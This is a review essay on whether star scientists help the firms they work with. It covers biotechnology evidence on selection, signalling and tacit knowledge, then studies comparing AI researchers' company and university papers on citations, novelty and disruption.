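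Zucker and colleagues conclude that universities helped local firms through "market transactions rather than uncompensated spillovers". On their account, what looked like knowledge spilling over from a university was mostly the result of particular firms paying particular professors. Natural excludability would explain how the professors could charge, and the benefits were local because a professor with a university laboratory could most easily work with a nearby firm.

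Joint articles alone could not establish that a star had a financial tie to a firm, since two scientists can write a paper together without any money changing hands, so the interviews were an important part of the argument. All of these stars were either full employees of a firm or had an explicit contract with one. Because of the equity and exclusivity agreements that Armstrong found, the researchers describe the stars as "vertically integrated" into the company, meaning that the firm treated the professor more like part of its own organisation than like an outside supplier.

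Researchers on the wider project interviewed more than 100 scientists, executives and officials in the United States, Japan, Europe and Australia, and these interviews supported the same conclusion. Zucker and Darby report that the stars knew very well what their discoveries were worth, and either founded companies based on them or traded them to existing companies. The scientists generally agreed that a joint article indicated real collaboration in the laboratory and a shared interest in the result.

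This evidence is persuasive about the stars who worked with firms. But Armstrong interviewed only stars with linked articles, so he could not learn what other stars told their neighbours for free. A contract also shows only that the firm paid something, not that it paid the full value of what it learned. A company that gave a professor 2% of its shares for a technique worth half the company's value would have received a large spillover even though it had signed a contract.

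Firms that had raised more venture capital had more patents, and adding the science measures to the model hardly changed this relationship. The researchers infer that venture capitalists in the 1980s did not distinguish much between firms on scientific depth. If investors had chosen firms mainly for their star coauthors, funding and joint articles would have been more closely correlated, and controlling for one should have weakened the estimated effect of the other. The result counts somewhat against the signalling hypothesis, although investors may have responded to famous founders and advisers who never published with the firm.

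### How the stars' own research fared

In Zucker and Darby's figures up to 1990, stars who held patents and had at some point belonged to a firm received 9.17 times as many citations a year to their sequence articles as stars who had never patented or published with a firm. This suggests the opposite of what Zucker and Darby had initially expected, which was that commercial work would take stars away from science.

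This figure compares the two extremes and leaves out everyone in between, including professors who kept their university post and wrote a few articles with a firm. It may also depend on very few people, since in the 1994 data one person dominated the citations to stars who had started their publishing careers in firms.

Comparing the same scientists at different times is more informative, because it removes fixed differences in ability. Zucker and Darby found that stars published more articles, and that those articles were cited more often, while they had ties to firms than before or after. Japanese stars also published more while they worked with firms, but the increase in their citation rate was not statistically significant.

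Zucker and Darby's explanation is that stars put part of their commercial gains into their own research, so firms became a source of funds alongside government grants. A company laboratory could also provide equipment and staff that a university could not afford. However, a firm may be drawn to a scientist who is already in an unusually productive period and would have published the articles anyway. The comparison also covers only articles about genetic sequences, so it would not show whether a star neglected other research or their students.

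### Established drug companies

Most of the firms in the national study were young, and many had developed around a new technique. In *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson (1998) studied established pharmaceutical companies, which already had large laboratories and did not need a professor to get started.

Cockburn and Henderson measured each company's connection to public science by counting the papers its researchers wrote with scientists at universities and other publicly funded institutions, whether or not those scientists were stars. The better-connected companies were more productive at discovering drugs, so the association between joint papers and success was not confined to start-ups or to a few hundred exceptional scientists.

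The connected companies were also more likely to invest in their own basic research and to reward staff for publishing. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as absorptive capacity, which a company builds by doing some science itself and employing people who take part in the wider scientific community.

A company that promotes scientists for their publications will probably recruit people who already know professors and want to write with them, which makes the joint papers harder to interpret. Its researchers may discover more drugs because they learn from the professors, because they are better scientists, or because the company manages research well. A rival that began writing papers with professors but changed nothing else might gain much less than the correlation between joint papers and drug discovery suggests.

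## Whether the scientist causes the firm's success

Biotechnology firms that published with stars had more patents, products and employees than other firms. To find out whether the stars caused this, we would ideally assign stars to firms at random and compare the firms ten years later. Nobody can do that, so economists study matches that scientists and firms made for their own reasons.

If stars are good at picking firms, selection alone can produce a sizeable difference. Suppose 50 of 100 firms have a good project and expect four patents each, while the other 50 have a weak project and expect two. Stars join 20 of the good firms and 5 of the weak ones, and contribute nothing to either. The 25 firms with stars then average 3.6 patents and the other 75 average 2.8, so anyone who simply compared the two groups would credit the stars with 29% more patents. Zucker and colleagues' controls for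 age, funding and technology remove this bias only if they capture what the stars knew about each project.

Some firms may also have had many linked articles because they were already doing well. A linked article needs coauthors from the firm, and a firm with more money can employ more research scientists to write one. Zucker and Darby thought that stars published more while tied to firms because the firms helped to pay for the research. The yearly patent data help a little to show which came first, but a firm's prospects can improve well before its patents show it.

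On the other hand, firms gave stars shares and paid them under contract, which they were unlikely to do for long if they got nothing in return. This favours a causal reading, although the firms may have gained a famous name or the rights to an invention rather than help with laboratory work.

### Which stars began working with firms

In *Determinants of embodied technology transfer from stars to firms*, Zucker, Darby and Torero (2000) observe that starting to work with a firm is much like taking a second job, since the star rarely leaves the university for full-time employment. They therefore use a standard model of job changes, in which a scientist has a reservation wage, the lowest offer they would accept, and starts working with a firm once an offer exceeds it. Better scientists should get better offers, and scientists who meet more firms should get more offers.

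In *Labor Mobility from Academe to Commerce*, Zucker and colleagues measured how long stars took to begin working with a firm. Apart from the effects of quality and local firms, they found that stars moved faster if their research focused more on humans and if they had more outside coauthors. Top universities nearby slowed the move. The 1997 version of the study attributes this to competing offers, since a star who moves to another university remains an academic for longer.

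That version also looked separately at stars who took full-time jobs in firms and those who worked with firms part-time. Only the scientist's quality was significant for both groups. In the published version, Zucker and colleagues describe the two kinds of move as similar, but the results for full-time moves were less significant because there were fewer such moves.

The stars who joined firms were already better than the rest, which mainly weakens claims that firms made scientists more productive. It is less of a problem for claims that stars helped firms, since a firm that hires an unusually good scientist is paying for that quality. The effect of productive local stars already in firms is more worrying for those claims, because a local boom could attract scientists and help every firm in the area at the same time.

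The effect of outside coauthors also makes it harder to use linked articles to measure shared work. Scientists who often write with people elsewhere may be more likely to publish with a firm's staff, while others may do just as much for a firm without publishing a joint article with its staff.

None of these results shows whether stars chose the better firms within an area, so we can't tell how much of the difference between firms comes from selection.

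### Investors and famous names

A stock-market listing is a good place to look for signalling, because many buyers cannot judge the science. Higgins, Stephan and Thursby (2011) studied biotechnology firms selling shares to the public for the first time and found that those with star scientists obtained higher valuations, according to *When Stars Shine* (Fuller and Rothaermel, 2012). *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) adds that having a Nobel laureate made more difference when the other available measures of the firm's quality were worse.

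Signalling predicts this, because an investor who can already see that a firm has a promising drug in trials has little need of a laureate's name. The finding could also mean that firms with little to show most need a laureate's advice. Either way, a valuation records what investors believed when the firm sold its shares, and they may have been wrong about how many drugs it would produce.

Zucker and colleagues replied to Stephan and Everhart (1998) that most scientists in top management had been there since the firm's founding. This reply does not apply to these laureates, because they sat on scientific advisory boards.

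Cleaner evidence that a name can matter apart from the quality of the work comes from outside biotechnology. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) of proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Some announcements of new proposals gave only the first author followed by "et al.", which hid some well-known names. The visibility of a high-status name affected how much discussion a proposal attracted and how likely it was to be published. This shows that such signals exist, but the readers were looking at technical documents, so we can't infer from the study how much a name is worth to a company.

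Fuller and Rothaermel tried to separate selection from the scientist's own contribution. They followed 238 American start-ups that had raised venture capital and were working on professors' patented inventions. About 42% were in biotechnology, the largest of several industries. Of the 238 start-ups, 117 had a professor among their founders.

Fuller and Rothaermel reasoned that professors know which of their inventions are most promising, start companies based on those, and leave the rest for others to license. A company with a professor among its founders should therefore do better than one that licenses a professor's invention, even if the professor adds nothing after the founding. Stars and other professors both have this knowledge, so if stars' companies do better than other professors' companies, the difference should come from the stars' ability, contacts or reputation.

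They counted a start-up as successful if it had listed on a stock market by the end of 2005. About one start-up in nine had a star founder, defined as a professor among the most cited 0.5% of researchers in their field. They report odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that a listing was more likely. The ratio was 2.56 for a star founder, after controlling for faculty founders in general, and 1.01 for faculty founders in general. Because they standardised their variables, these ratios show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

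One weakness in the reasoning is that stars probably have better inventions to choose from, so their companies could also do better through selection.

The result also depends on what counts as success. The main comparison covers 177 start-ups that had either listed their shares or remained private, and excludes those that failed or were sold. The effect of star founders was no longer statistically significant when Fuller and Rothaermel counted good acquisitions as successes, or when they included all 238 firms. They argue that a listing is the clearest sign of success, since some acquisitions are fire sales. But stars' companies may have been more likely to list their shares than to sell to a larger firm, without doing better overall.

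Fuller and Rothaermel favour signalling as an explanation because stars seemed to matter most where venture capital was scarce. The odds ratio for a star founder was 12.62 outside the Boston, New York and San Francisco areas, compared with 2.39 within them, which was not statistically significant. However, only 83 start-ups were outside these areas. If stars founded the same share of those start-ups as of the whole sample, the larger ratio is based on about nine star-founded companies.

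They draw a similar conclusion from universities, because star founders had a significant effect outside the ten universities with the most federal science funding but not within them. But the ratios, 2.31 and 1.52, are close enough that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Another of their checks is hard to reconcile with signalling. Membership of the National Academies, one of the highest honours for American scientists and engineers, did not predict a listing, even though investors should recognise it more easily than a high citation count. Fuller and Rothaermel suggest that citations may better measure what a scientist actually knows, which would support the knowledge-transfer explanation.

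Their interviews also support the knowledge-transfer explanation. A professor who had founded several biomedical firms said that inventors try many things that fail and don't patent or publish the failures. A company with the inventor on its staff can avoid repeating them. Fuller and Rothaermel report an estimate that a university patent contains only 20 to 50% of the information a firm needs to commercialise the invention. However, founders have an interest in believing that their companies need them.

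Looser ties to a scientist may help a firm less. Fuller and Rothaermel cite an earlier study of 79 start-ups in Georgia Tech's incubator, in which having a professor as a founder made a difference to early performance but having one as a consultant did not. This may be because tacit knowledge takes close work to pass on. It could also reflect selection, since professors may found the companies they believe in and only advise the others.

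### The star and the rest of the company

A start-up may depend on its founder, but an established drug company has hundreds of scientists and many other sources of ideas. In *When Are Assets Complementary?*, Hess and Rothaermel (2011) followed 108 pharmaceutical companies, all of which predated genetic engineering, from 1974 to 2003.

Hess and Rothaermel searched more than 672,000 journal articles and linked the authors to the companies. To count as a star, a scientist needed more than 28 articles and at least 861 citations. Only 1,071 of about 171,000 authors qualified, but they received 22% of the citations. The average company had 23 stars and 211 other publishing scientists in a given year.

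Companies with more non-star scientists had more citation-weighted patents and more new drugs entering preclinical testing, even after allowing for the number of stars and for research spending. Hess and Rothaermel note that this agrees with their 2007 study.

The results for stars were less stable. In the simplest model, the number of stars had no significant effect on patents, and its coefficient for new drugs was negative. The coefficient for new drugs became positive once Hess and Rothaermel allowed for diminishing returns. This could mean that a company benefits from its first few stars and gains little from having many more, but the result is not very convincing because its sign depends on the shape of the curve.

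Hess and Rothaermel also compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies, such as better management, that might attract stars and raise output. The coefficient on stars in the patent model then became negative and statistically significant, though the curve turned upwards at higher numbers of stars. They suspect that the model was picking up random error. They may be right, but this comparison deals with selection more directly than their preferred model does, and it gives little support to the idea that stars raised a company's patenting.

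They mainly studied how stars combined with alliances. A research alliance with a university or a biotechnology firm gives a drug company access to early-stage science, and so does a star. The two were partial substitutes, in that a company with more research alliances gained less from its stars. Merck, for example, preferred to use its own stars to explore new areas, whereas Eli Lilly relied more on alliances. If an alliance can replace a star, then what a drug company needs is access to new science, and it may not matter much which people provide it.

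Stars were more valuable to companies that also had alliances for later stages such as development, manufacturing and licensing. This held for new drugs but not for patents. In a further check, the pattern appeared only in companies with more scientists than average. The evidence about new drugs is also limited, because the estimates for both kinds of alliance are less than 1.9 times their standard errors, and the usual two-sided test requires 1.96.

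Hess and Rothaermel measured stars in the same year as patents and drugs, so they cannot show which came first. A company with a successful drug can afford to hire more scientists. They also identified stars by the company listed on the scientists' articles, so the results may not apply to a professor who works with a firm but lists only the university.

A star's performance can depend on the organisation too. Agrawal and colleagues cite Groysberg and colleagues (2008), who studied security analysts, the people who write investment reports for financial firms. Star analysts did worse after moving to a new firm, but the drop was smaller if the new firm had better capabilities or if the analysts brought members of their old team. A drug company that hires a leading biologist away from a well-run laboratory may likewise get less than the biologist's record suggests.

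According to Agrawal and colleagues, Kehoe and Tzabbar (2015) found that stars with broad expertise who collaborated often improved their colleagues' productivity the most. A star who works alone on a narrow topic may add little beyond their own output, and may take up money and posts that would otherwise have gone to colleagues.

### When a star arrives or leaves

Agrawal and coauthors studied university departments, rather than firms, to see what happens to colleagues when a star arrives. They used articles published between 1980 and 2008 from 140 departments of evolutionary biology. They defined a star as a scientist above the 90th percentile for articles weighted by citations, and 106 of the departments hired one.

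They compared the change in each department after its first star arrived with the change over the same years in departments that had not hired one by then. This controls for lasting differences between departments and for trends that affect all of them. Output per scientist, excluding the star's own articles, rose by about 46%. The scientists who were already there did not become more productive overall. Most of the gain came from later recruits, whose previous work was about 64% better by the citation-weighted measure.

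The average for existing staff combines different results for those who worked on related topics and those who did not. Scientists who had cited the star's work before the star arrived became 96% more productive, but they made up only 9% of the existing staff. The estimate for the others was about −16% and not statistically significant. Much of the benefit to related colleagues seemed to come from writing articles with the star, which supports Zucker and Darby's view that people learn by working with the discoverer. But stars may also choose coauthors who already collaborate easily.

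Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that departments hired stars because they were already improving, since output was flat in the years before the star arrived. Controlling for National Science Foundation grants made little difference to the results. They also found no significant change in developmental biology at the same universities, which should have benefited if the universities had simply become richer. A private gift to the evolutionary biology department alone could still have paid for both the star and the better recruits, so they treat their results as only suggestive of a causal effect.

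The table below gives percentage changes calculated from their coefficients. The second column comes from a model that allows each department its own long-run trend, and the third comes from a similar model that includes both arrivals and departures. Estimates marked "ns" are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Star arrives | Star arrives, with department trends | Star leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
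| Department output, excluding the star | +46% | +22% | −17% |
| Output per existing scientist | −6% (ns) | −10% (ns) | −21% |
| Quality of new recruits | +64% | +180% | −45% |

Allowing for department trends halves the effect on output and makes the effect on recruits much larger. Both effects remain statistically significant, but their size is evidently uncertain.

Existing staff gained nothing overall from a star's arrival, but they lost about a fifth of their output when one left. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that departing stars, unlike new arrivals, had built working relationships with the staff. Another possibility is that stars leave departments that are getting worse.

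Forced departures are therefore more informative. Agrawal and colleagues describe two studies by Waldinger of scientists whom the Nazi regime dismissed from German universities. In the first (2012), the scientists who remained in the affected departments did not become less productive. In the second (2016), the departments' output fell considerably because they found it harder to recruit other successful scientists. Research teams were less important in the 1930s than they are now, so colleagues may have had less to lose from a dismissal.

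If this applies to firms, a star could cause a firm's success without teaching its staff. Young biologists choosing between two biotechnology companies might join the one with the famous founder, and that company would then have better scientists. This is similar to signalling, except that the founder's name attracts employees instead of investors. It may also do little for science as a whole, because the better recruits one employer gains are lost to another.

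There is some evidence that inventors depend on a star's presence more than other scientists do. Azoulay and colleagues found that when elite life scientists changed institutions, citations linking articles to patents fell at the place they had left, and citations between patents fell even more, while citations between articles barely changed. This fits the theory that commercial use of a discovery requires tacit knowledge. However, these scientists chose when and where to move, and a patent citation may never lead to a successful product.

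### When a star dies

Deaths avoid this problem because they are not usually caused by changes in collaborators' prospects. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied the coauthors of academic stars who died unexpectedly. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell and stayed lower.

The decline was greatest among coauthors who worked on similar topics. It is not clear why the topic would matter so much if the coauthors had lost only a famous name on their articles. The pattern fits a loss of ideas or know-how better, though stars might also have been better at persuading editors and funders in their own specialty. Oettl (2012) found that when especially helpful scientists died, their coauthors published as much as before, but the quality of their work fell.

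*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) looks beyond coauthors to whole fields. It covers 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly.

For each article that a scientist had led in their last five years, the researchers used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find other articles on the same topic. The algorithm uses keywords, titles and abstracts, but not authors or citations. They treated each set of related articles as a small subfield. They then matched the 3,076 subfields of the dead scientists to 31,142 subfields of living stars of similar age, whose articles had appeared in the same journals and years and had similar numbers of citations.

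After a star's death, articles by former collaborators fell by 20.7% compared with the matched subfields, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, total output rose by an estimated 5.2%, though the estimate was not precise enough to rule out no change.

Most of the new articles came from scientists who had not previously been active in the subfield. The articles addressed the subfield's mainstream topics but drew on different and more recent research, and generally did not cite the star. They were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

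Few of the stars seem to have kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals themselves. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Newcomers mainly entered subfields that had lost an especially eminent star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Newcomers were also less common where the star's collaborators still had influence over funding or publication. These comparisons between subfields are only correlations, because the subfields may differ in other ways.

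The results suggest that working closely with one star can put a firm at a disadvantage. The firm's scientists may benefit from the star's knowledge but also adopt the star's view of which approaches are worth trying. A competitor with no tie to the star could then find a better approach.

However, these studies concern academic fields, and Azoulay and colleagues could not systematically identify scientists who worked for companies. Their method may even have counted some company scientists as non-collaborators although they had coauthored with a star. The evidence from the deaths supports one part of the causal argument about biotechnology, that people who work closely with a star lose something when the star is gone. It does not show whether a firm would also lose patents or products.

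It would be difficult to repeat this study with biotechnology firms. The 452 scientists who died were about 3.5% of the 12,935 in Azoulay and colleagues' data, over 29 years. The same rate would give only about 11 deaths among Zucker and colleagues' 327 stars, and fewer among those who worked with a firm. With so few cases, the effect on the firms would have to be very large to be distinguishable from chance.

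## Publication records of AI researchers with two affiliations

An AI professor who works for a university and a company at the same time writes some papers with each team, so we can compare papers by the same person in the same year. Economists could not make this comparison in biotechnology, and it removes much of the selection that made the biotechnology results hard to interpret.

The biotechnology studies counted firms' patents, products and employees, whereas studies of AI researchers mostly count citations to their papers. Citations indicate how much other scientists used the work. A professor's work could bring a company many citations but no useful product, or the reverse.

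In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) used this comparison to ask when companies help basic science and when they harm it. The study is a draft from his doctorate at Harvard Business School. His CV, *Daniel Yue Vita*, still listed it as in preparation for journal submission after he had become an assistant professor.

### Resources and constraints

Yue begins with Geoffrey Hinton, who took leave from the University of Toronto to join Google. In 2015 Hinton and two coauthors released a paper on distillation, a way of training a small neural network to do nearly as well as a large one. Google was interested because small networks can run on phones. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea almost a decade earlier, but Google's computers and its speech and image data let Hinton's team extend it to neural networks and test it at scale. By May 2023 the paper had more than 14,000 citations.

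In Yue's model, a researcher has several possible projects, each with a scientific value S and a value to the firm F. A university researcher picks the project with the highest S. A firm researcher picks the one with the highest F, but the firm's data, computers and engineers multiply the scientific value of the result by R. Suppose there are three projects:

| Project | Scientific value (S) | Value to the firm (F) |
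|---|---|---|
| Choosing cancer treatments | 10 | 3 |
| Shrinking neural networks | 8 | 9 |
| Tuning the firm's search engine | 3 | 6 |

At a university, the researcher works on cancer treatments and produces a paper worth 10 to science. At a firm, the same researcher works on shrinking neural networks and produces a paper worth 8 × R. If R is 1.5, that paper is worth 12, so science gains even though the firm's project was less valuable to begin with. If R is below 1.25, science loses. Even with R at 1.5, science loses if the search engine project becomes worth 10 to the firm, because the researcher then works on that and produces a paper worth only 4.5.

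Now suppose the cancer project is unavailable. The researcher would choose to shrink neural networks in either place, and the paper would be worth 8 at the university and 12 at the firm. The researcher gets the firm's resources without giving anything up. Yue therefore expects the firm's advantage to be largest among the best papers, many of which come from projects that both the firm and other scientists value.

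In the model, a researcher works in only one place. A professor with two posts could do the cancer project at the university and the neural network project at the firm, without giving up either. This is a good reason to want a joint appointment, but it means the professor's two sets of papers start from different ideas.

### The researchers in the sample

Yue started with 82,359 papers from leading AI conferences and added their authors' other publications from Scopus, a database of scientific papers. He found 3,965 dual-affiliated researchers. For each researcher, he took all papers from any year when they listed both affiliations on a paper. He left out papers with more than ten authors or more than two dual-affiliated authors.

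This gave 77,847 paper-researcher pairs. A paper with two dual-affiliated authors appears twice, so there are about 62,000 different papers. Hinton's distillation paper would not qualify because Yue included only journal articles and conference papers, and it was rejected by a conference and never formally published.

In 2018, for example, Joelle Pineau wrote with colleagues from industry about how to do reliable research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. She wrote with only university coauthors about adapting cancer treatment in mice and controlling a smart wheelchair. Yue compares the citations to these two groups of papers. He also quotes a 2019 Financial Times article, which reported that Pineau spent half her time on university research and had given up teaching entirely.

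Yue measures company involvement in a paper as a share of its authors. Suppose two Facebook employees and a McGill student write a paper with a professor who lists both McGill and Facebook. The employees count as one each, the student as zero and the professor as a half, so the company share is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. In the sample, 56% of papers had no company involvement, and only 5% were written entirely by company authors.

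Most of these researchers, unlike Pineau, were dual-affiliated for a single year, and the median researcher had only one paper that listed both employers. They were mostly established scientists, with a median of 56 publications over their careers. Some may have been changing jobs, in which case Yue may be comparing papers from the old job with papers from the new one. The few researchers with long joint appointments account for many of the years in the data.

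The affiliations in Yue's data may contain errors. Yamauchi and Katsurai (*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) studied AAAI and IJCAI, two of the conferences Yue used. They took affiliations directly from the papers because, they write, the usual databases omit papers from these conferences or record them inaccurately. Yue cleaned the Scopus labels and checked them by eye, concentrating on the institutions with the most papers, so mistakes are more likely for small companies.

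### How much of the citation gap remains

At the top AI conferences, papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations in their first five years, 202% more than the 38 received by papers without much company involvement. Among papers by dual-affiliated researchers, the averages were about 41 and 24, a gap of 70.8%. Restricting the comparison to people who had worked with both kinds of institution therefore removed most of the difference.

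Yue then compared papers by the same researcher in the same year and controlled for the university and the co-authors' experience. Because citation rates differ between fields, he divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year.

| Comparison | Measure | Extra citations for company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All papers at top AI conferences | Citations | 202% |
| Papers by dual-affiliated researchers | Citations | 70.8% |
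| Same researcher and year, with controls | Citations | 24% (not statistically significant) |
| Same researcher and year, with controls | Citations relative to field | 12–44% |

The range in the last row comes from analysing the same papers in three ways. A plain comparison of averages gives 27%. Taking logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very highly cited papers, gives about 12%, and a Poisson model gives about 44%. Yue attributes most of the original 202% to selection, because the researchers companies attract would have received many citations anyway.

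The remaining 12–44% citation advantage is for a paper written entirely by company authors compared with one entirely by university authors, but few papers in the sample are entirely by company authors. Papers with any company involvement had an average company share of about 45%. At that share, the same estimates imply roughly 6–18% more citations than a university paper.

The smallest of the three estimates stayed near 11% when Yue looked only at papers written with previous collaborators, and rose to 19% for papers published after 2010. More than 20 companies contributed to the advantage, including the Chinese firms SenseTime, Tencent and Baidu, so it was not just due to Google.

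Where a paper appeared made more difference. When Yue also controlled for the specific company, the subject and the journal or conference, the estimate fell to 5.7% and was no longer statistically significant. He describes his result as robust to these controls, but that is true only for the most cited 1% of papers, not for the average. The drop does not refute him, because better papers are more likely to get into better conferences, so controlling for the conference hides part of the benefit. But it suggests that about half of the average advantage was associated with publishing in places where papers get more citations.

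### The most cited papers and the change of topic

Papers with company involvement were 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%, but only 11% more likely to be in the most cited half. Yue calls the most cited papers breakthroughs and takes this difference as support for his model.

However, we would expect some of this pattern even if companies improved every paper by the same amount. A small shift in a bell curve changes the middle only slightly but can greatly increase the number of cases at the far end. Yue simulated such a shift to see how much of the pattern it would explain.

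| Rank by citations relative to field | Observed increase in chances | Increase from a uniform shift |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 64% | 41% |
| Top 5% | 54% | 22% |
| Top 10% | 30% | 29% |
| Top 25% | 17% | 20% |
| Top 50% | 11% | 12% |

The observed figures are close to the simulated ones except in the top two rows. The estimate for the top 1% is imprecise enough that the true figure could easily be 41%. The simulated figure for the top 5% should lie between those for the top 10% and the top 1%, but it doesn't, so the gap in that row is probably smaller than it looks. There is reasonable evidence that company papers were more likely to become highly cited, but weaker evidence that companies helped the best papers disproportionately.

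The model also predicts that larger firms should help more. Yue measured a firm's resources by how much else it published in the same year. The estimated advantage was 14% for a firm with average resources and about 34% for one a standard deviation above average. This fits the idea that companies contribute data and computers, but firms that publish a lot are also better known, which may draw more attention to their papers.

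Researchers also changed topics when they worked with a company. A paper entirely by company authors was 6.8 percentage points more likely to be in computer science than a university paper, 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine and 2.3 points less likely to be in biochemistry. Few of these researchers' papers were in medicine or biochemistry, so the relative falls were large, at 53% and 74%. This is the clearest evidence that firms steer research. Pineau's work on mice and the wheelchair is a good example of research that might otherwise be lost. She kept working on such problems because she still had a university laboratory.

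### Why Yue calls the result a correlation

Yue describes his main estimate as a conditional correlation, meaning that the association remains after the controls but the company may not cause it. The controls account for differences between researchers, but not for differences between the ideas they take to each team. Companies may also decide not to publish some papers.

Yue argues that a professor would take the best ideas to a company only if its resources made those ideas more valuable. But a professor who spends most of the week at the company, as Yann LeCun did, may put more thought into each company paper. A professor may also feel that the employer who pays more should get the better ideas. Either could raise citations to company papers even if the company's data and computers made no difference.

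Yue thinks companies leave research unpublished when it could hurt their business, not when it is scientifically weak. However, company researchers may also not bother to write up minor results that a doctoral student would need to publish. If so, weak company papers would be missing from the data. This could not fully explain the results, because dropping the weakest papers would raise the chances of reaching the top 1% and the top half by the same proportion, while the observed increases were 64% for the top 1% and 11% for the top half.

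There is also a bias in the other direction. A professor who learns something at a company may use it in a university paper, and this would make the two groups of papers look more alike than they should.

The citation results cover only papers published before 2018, because Yue needed five years of citations for each. They include papers from 2017, when Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but almost none of the work that followed. If companies have since become more reluctant to publish their best research, the advantage may have shrunk.

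### Researchers who move to industry

Studies of people who leave universities for companies report less favourable results. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their research tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, on Schneier on Security, cites a 2025 paper, apparently the same one, which found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than those ten years in with average citations.

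*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares computer scientists who moved to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with others who moved to tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, the company group's output had fallen by 57% relative to the university group's, with AI papers down 46% and papers in other areas of computer science down about 65%. But the company group had become relatively more likely to write an AI paper that ranked in the most cited 10%.

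These results can be consistent with Yue's, because he measures citations per paper, not the number of papers a researcher writes. Suppose a professor writes ten papers a year with 20 citations each, for a total of 200 citations. If moving to a company cuts the number of papers by 57% and raises citations per paper by 44%, the professor writes 4.3 papers with about 29 citations each, for a total of 124. The professor's work as a whole then has less influence, even though the average paper has more. The two percentages come from different groups of people, so this example only shows how both findings could be true.

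Timing could also explain why the results differ. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found only a temporary rise in citations after researchers moved to industry. Yue looks at papers from the same year as the dual affiliation, and most of the researchers he studied had two affiliations for just one year, so he may have captured the rise but not the later decline.

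The companies may not have caused the decline. Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' scores. They compared authors whose papers it accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. Luck affects decisions on borderline papers, so the companies seem to recruit some people who have recently been lucky. We should expect their next papers to do less well wherever they work.

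Miserocchi and colleagues raise a similar concern about the number of papers. Researchers who moved to companies had been publishing more and more before they left, perhaps because they were trying to get hired. If so, the study would overstate the fall in output. Yue's comparison within a single year largely avoids this problem.

The findings on impact are harder to reconcile. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that impact fell, while Miserocchi and colleagues found more highly cited papers in AI but fewer in other areas of computer science. A measure that covers all of a researcher's work could therefore fall even if the AI papers improved.

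### Citations, novelty and disruption

A paper can receive many citations without changing the direction of research. The disruption index is an attempt to measure such change, based on whether later papers that cite a paper also cite the older work it built on. If they don't, the paper seems to have replaced that work, and if they do, it seems to have added to it.

Chow and Poon (2026), in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, applied the index to 399,881 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. The study was a student project at the University of Hong Kong. Their adjusted results for the chance of a paper being in the top 10% were:

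| Authors | Top 10% for citations | Top 10% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Universities and companies | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Companies only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

Company papers were about twice as likely as university papers to be highly cited, but somewhat less likely to be highly disruptive. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also found that industry papers did better on citations, but in its data on AI conferences, the average disruption index of industry papers was about 42% higher than that of academic papers.

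The choice of papers may explain the disagreement. Liang and colleagues studied conference papers, whereas Chow and Poon included journal articles and preprints from across the field. The index is also unreliable for papers with few citations, since a paper can get a high score if the one or two papers that cite it do not also cite its references. Universities probably publish more of these rarely cited papers. Liang and colleagues also compared averages, while Chow and Poon looked at the top 10%. It is therefore unclear which sector's work is more disruptive.

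The evidence on novelty is more consistent. Liang and colleagues measured how unusual each paper's combination of references was and found that university teams wrote more novel papers than industry teams, even after controlling for team size, seniority and field. The most unusual papers tended to combine distant subjects, such as one that applied neural networks to chest X-rays. Yue found that researchers did less medical work with company teams, so their work may have become less novel partly because they stopped working across fields.

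Liang and colleagues found that mixed teams of academic and industry researchers mostly resembled industry teams, with many citations and less novelty, rather than combining the strengths of both sides. However, mixed teams whose first and last authors were both academics produced more novel papers with fewer citations. The effect of a joint appointment on science may therefore depend on whether the professor leads projects or joins ones the company is already running.

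### What the companies gain

None of these studies tests whether AI companies that employ leading academics do better than those that don't. Yue says that citations are "the wrong metric" for what a firm gains, because a firm can benefit from changing a researcher's topic even if the papers get no more citations. When he wrote, Apple and Amazon hired researchers but typically did not let them publish, so a study of citations would not measure whatever they contributed.

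Yue suggests that a company could benefit from publishing influential work on a problem it cares about, because university researchers may take up the problem and solve parts of it for free. He calls this a knowledge spillback. His data offer limited support for it, since company involvement was associated with about 61% more citations from papers with substantial company authorship, some of which may have come from competitors, but only 11% more from other papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar combination of more citations and greater insularity.

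Working with professors seems to help companies produce prominent research. CSET's *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML* found that industrial laboratories' leading papers came more often from joint work with university authors. Such papers may help a company recruit, but they do not show that its products improved.

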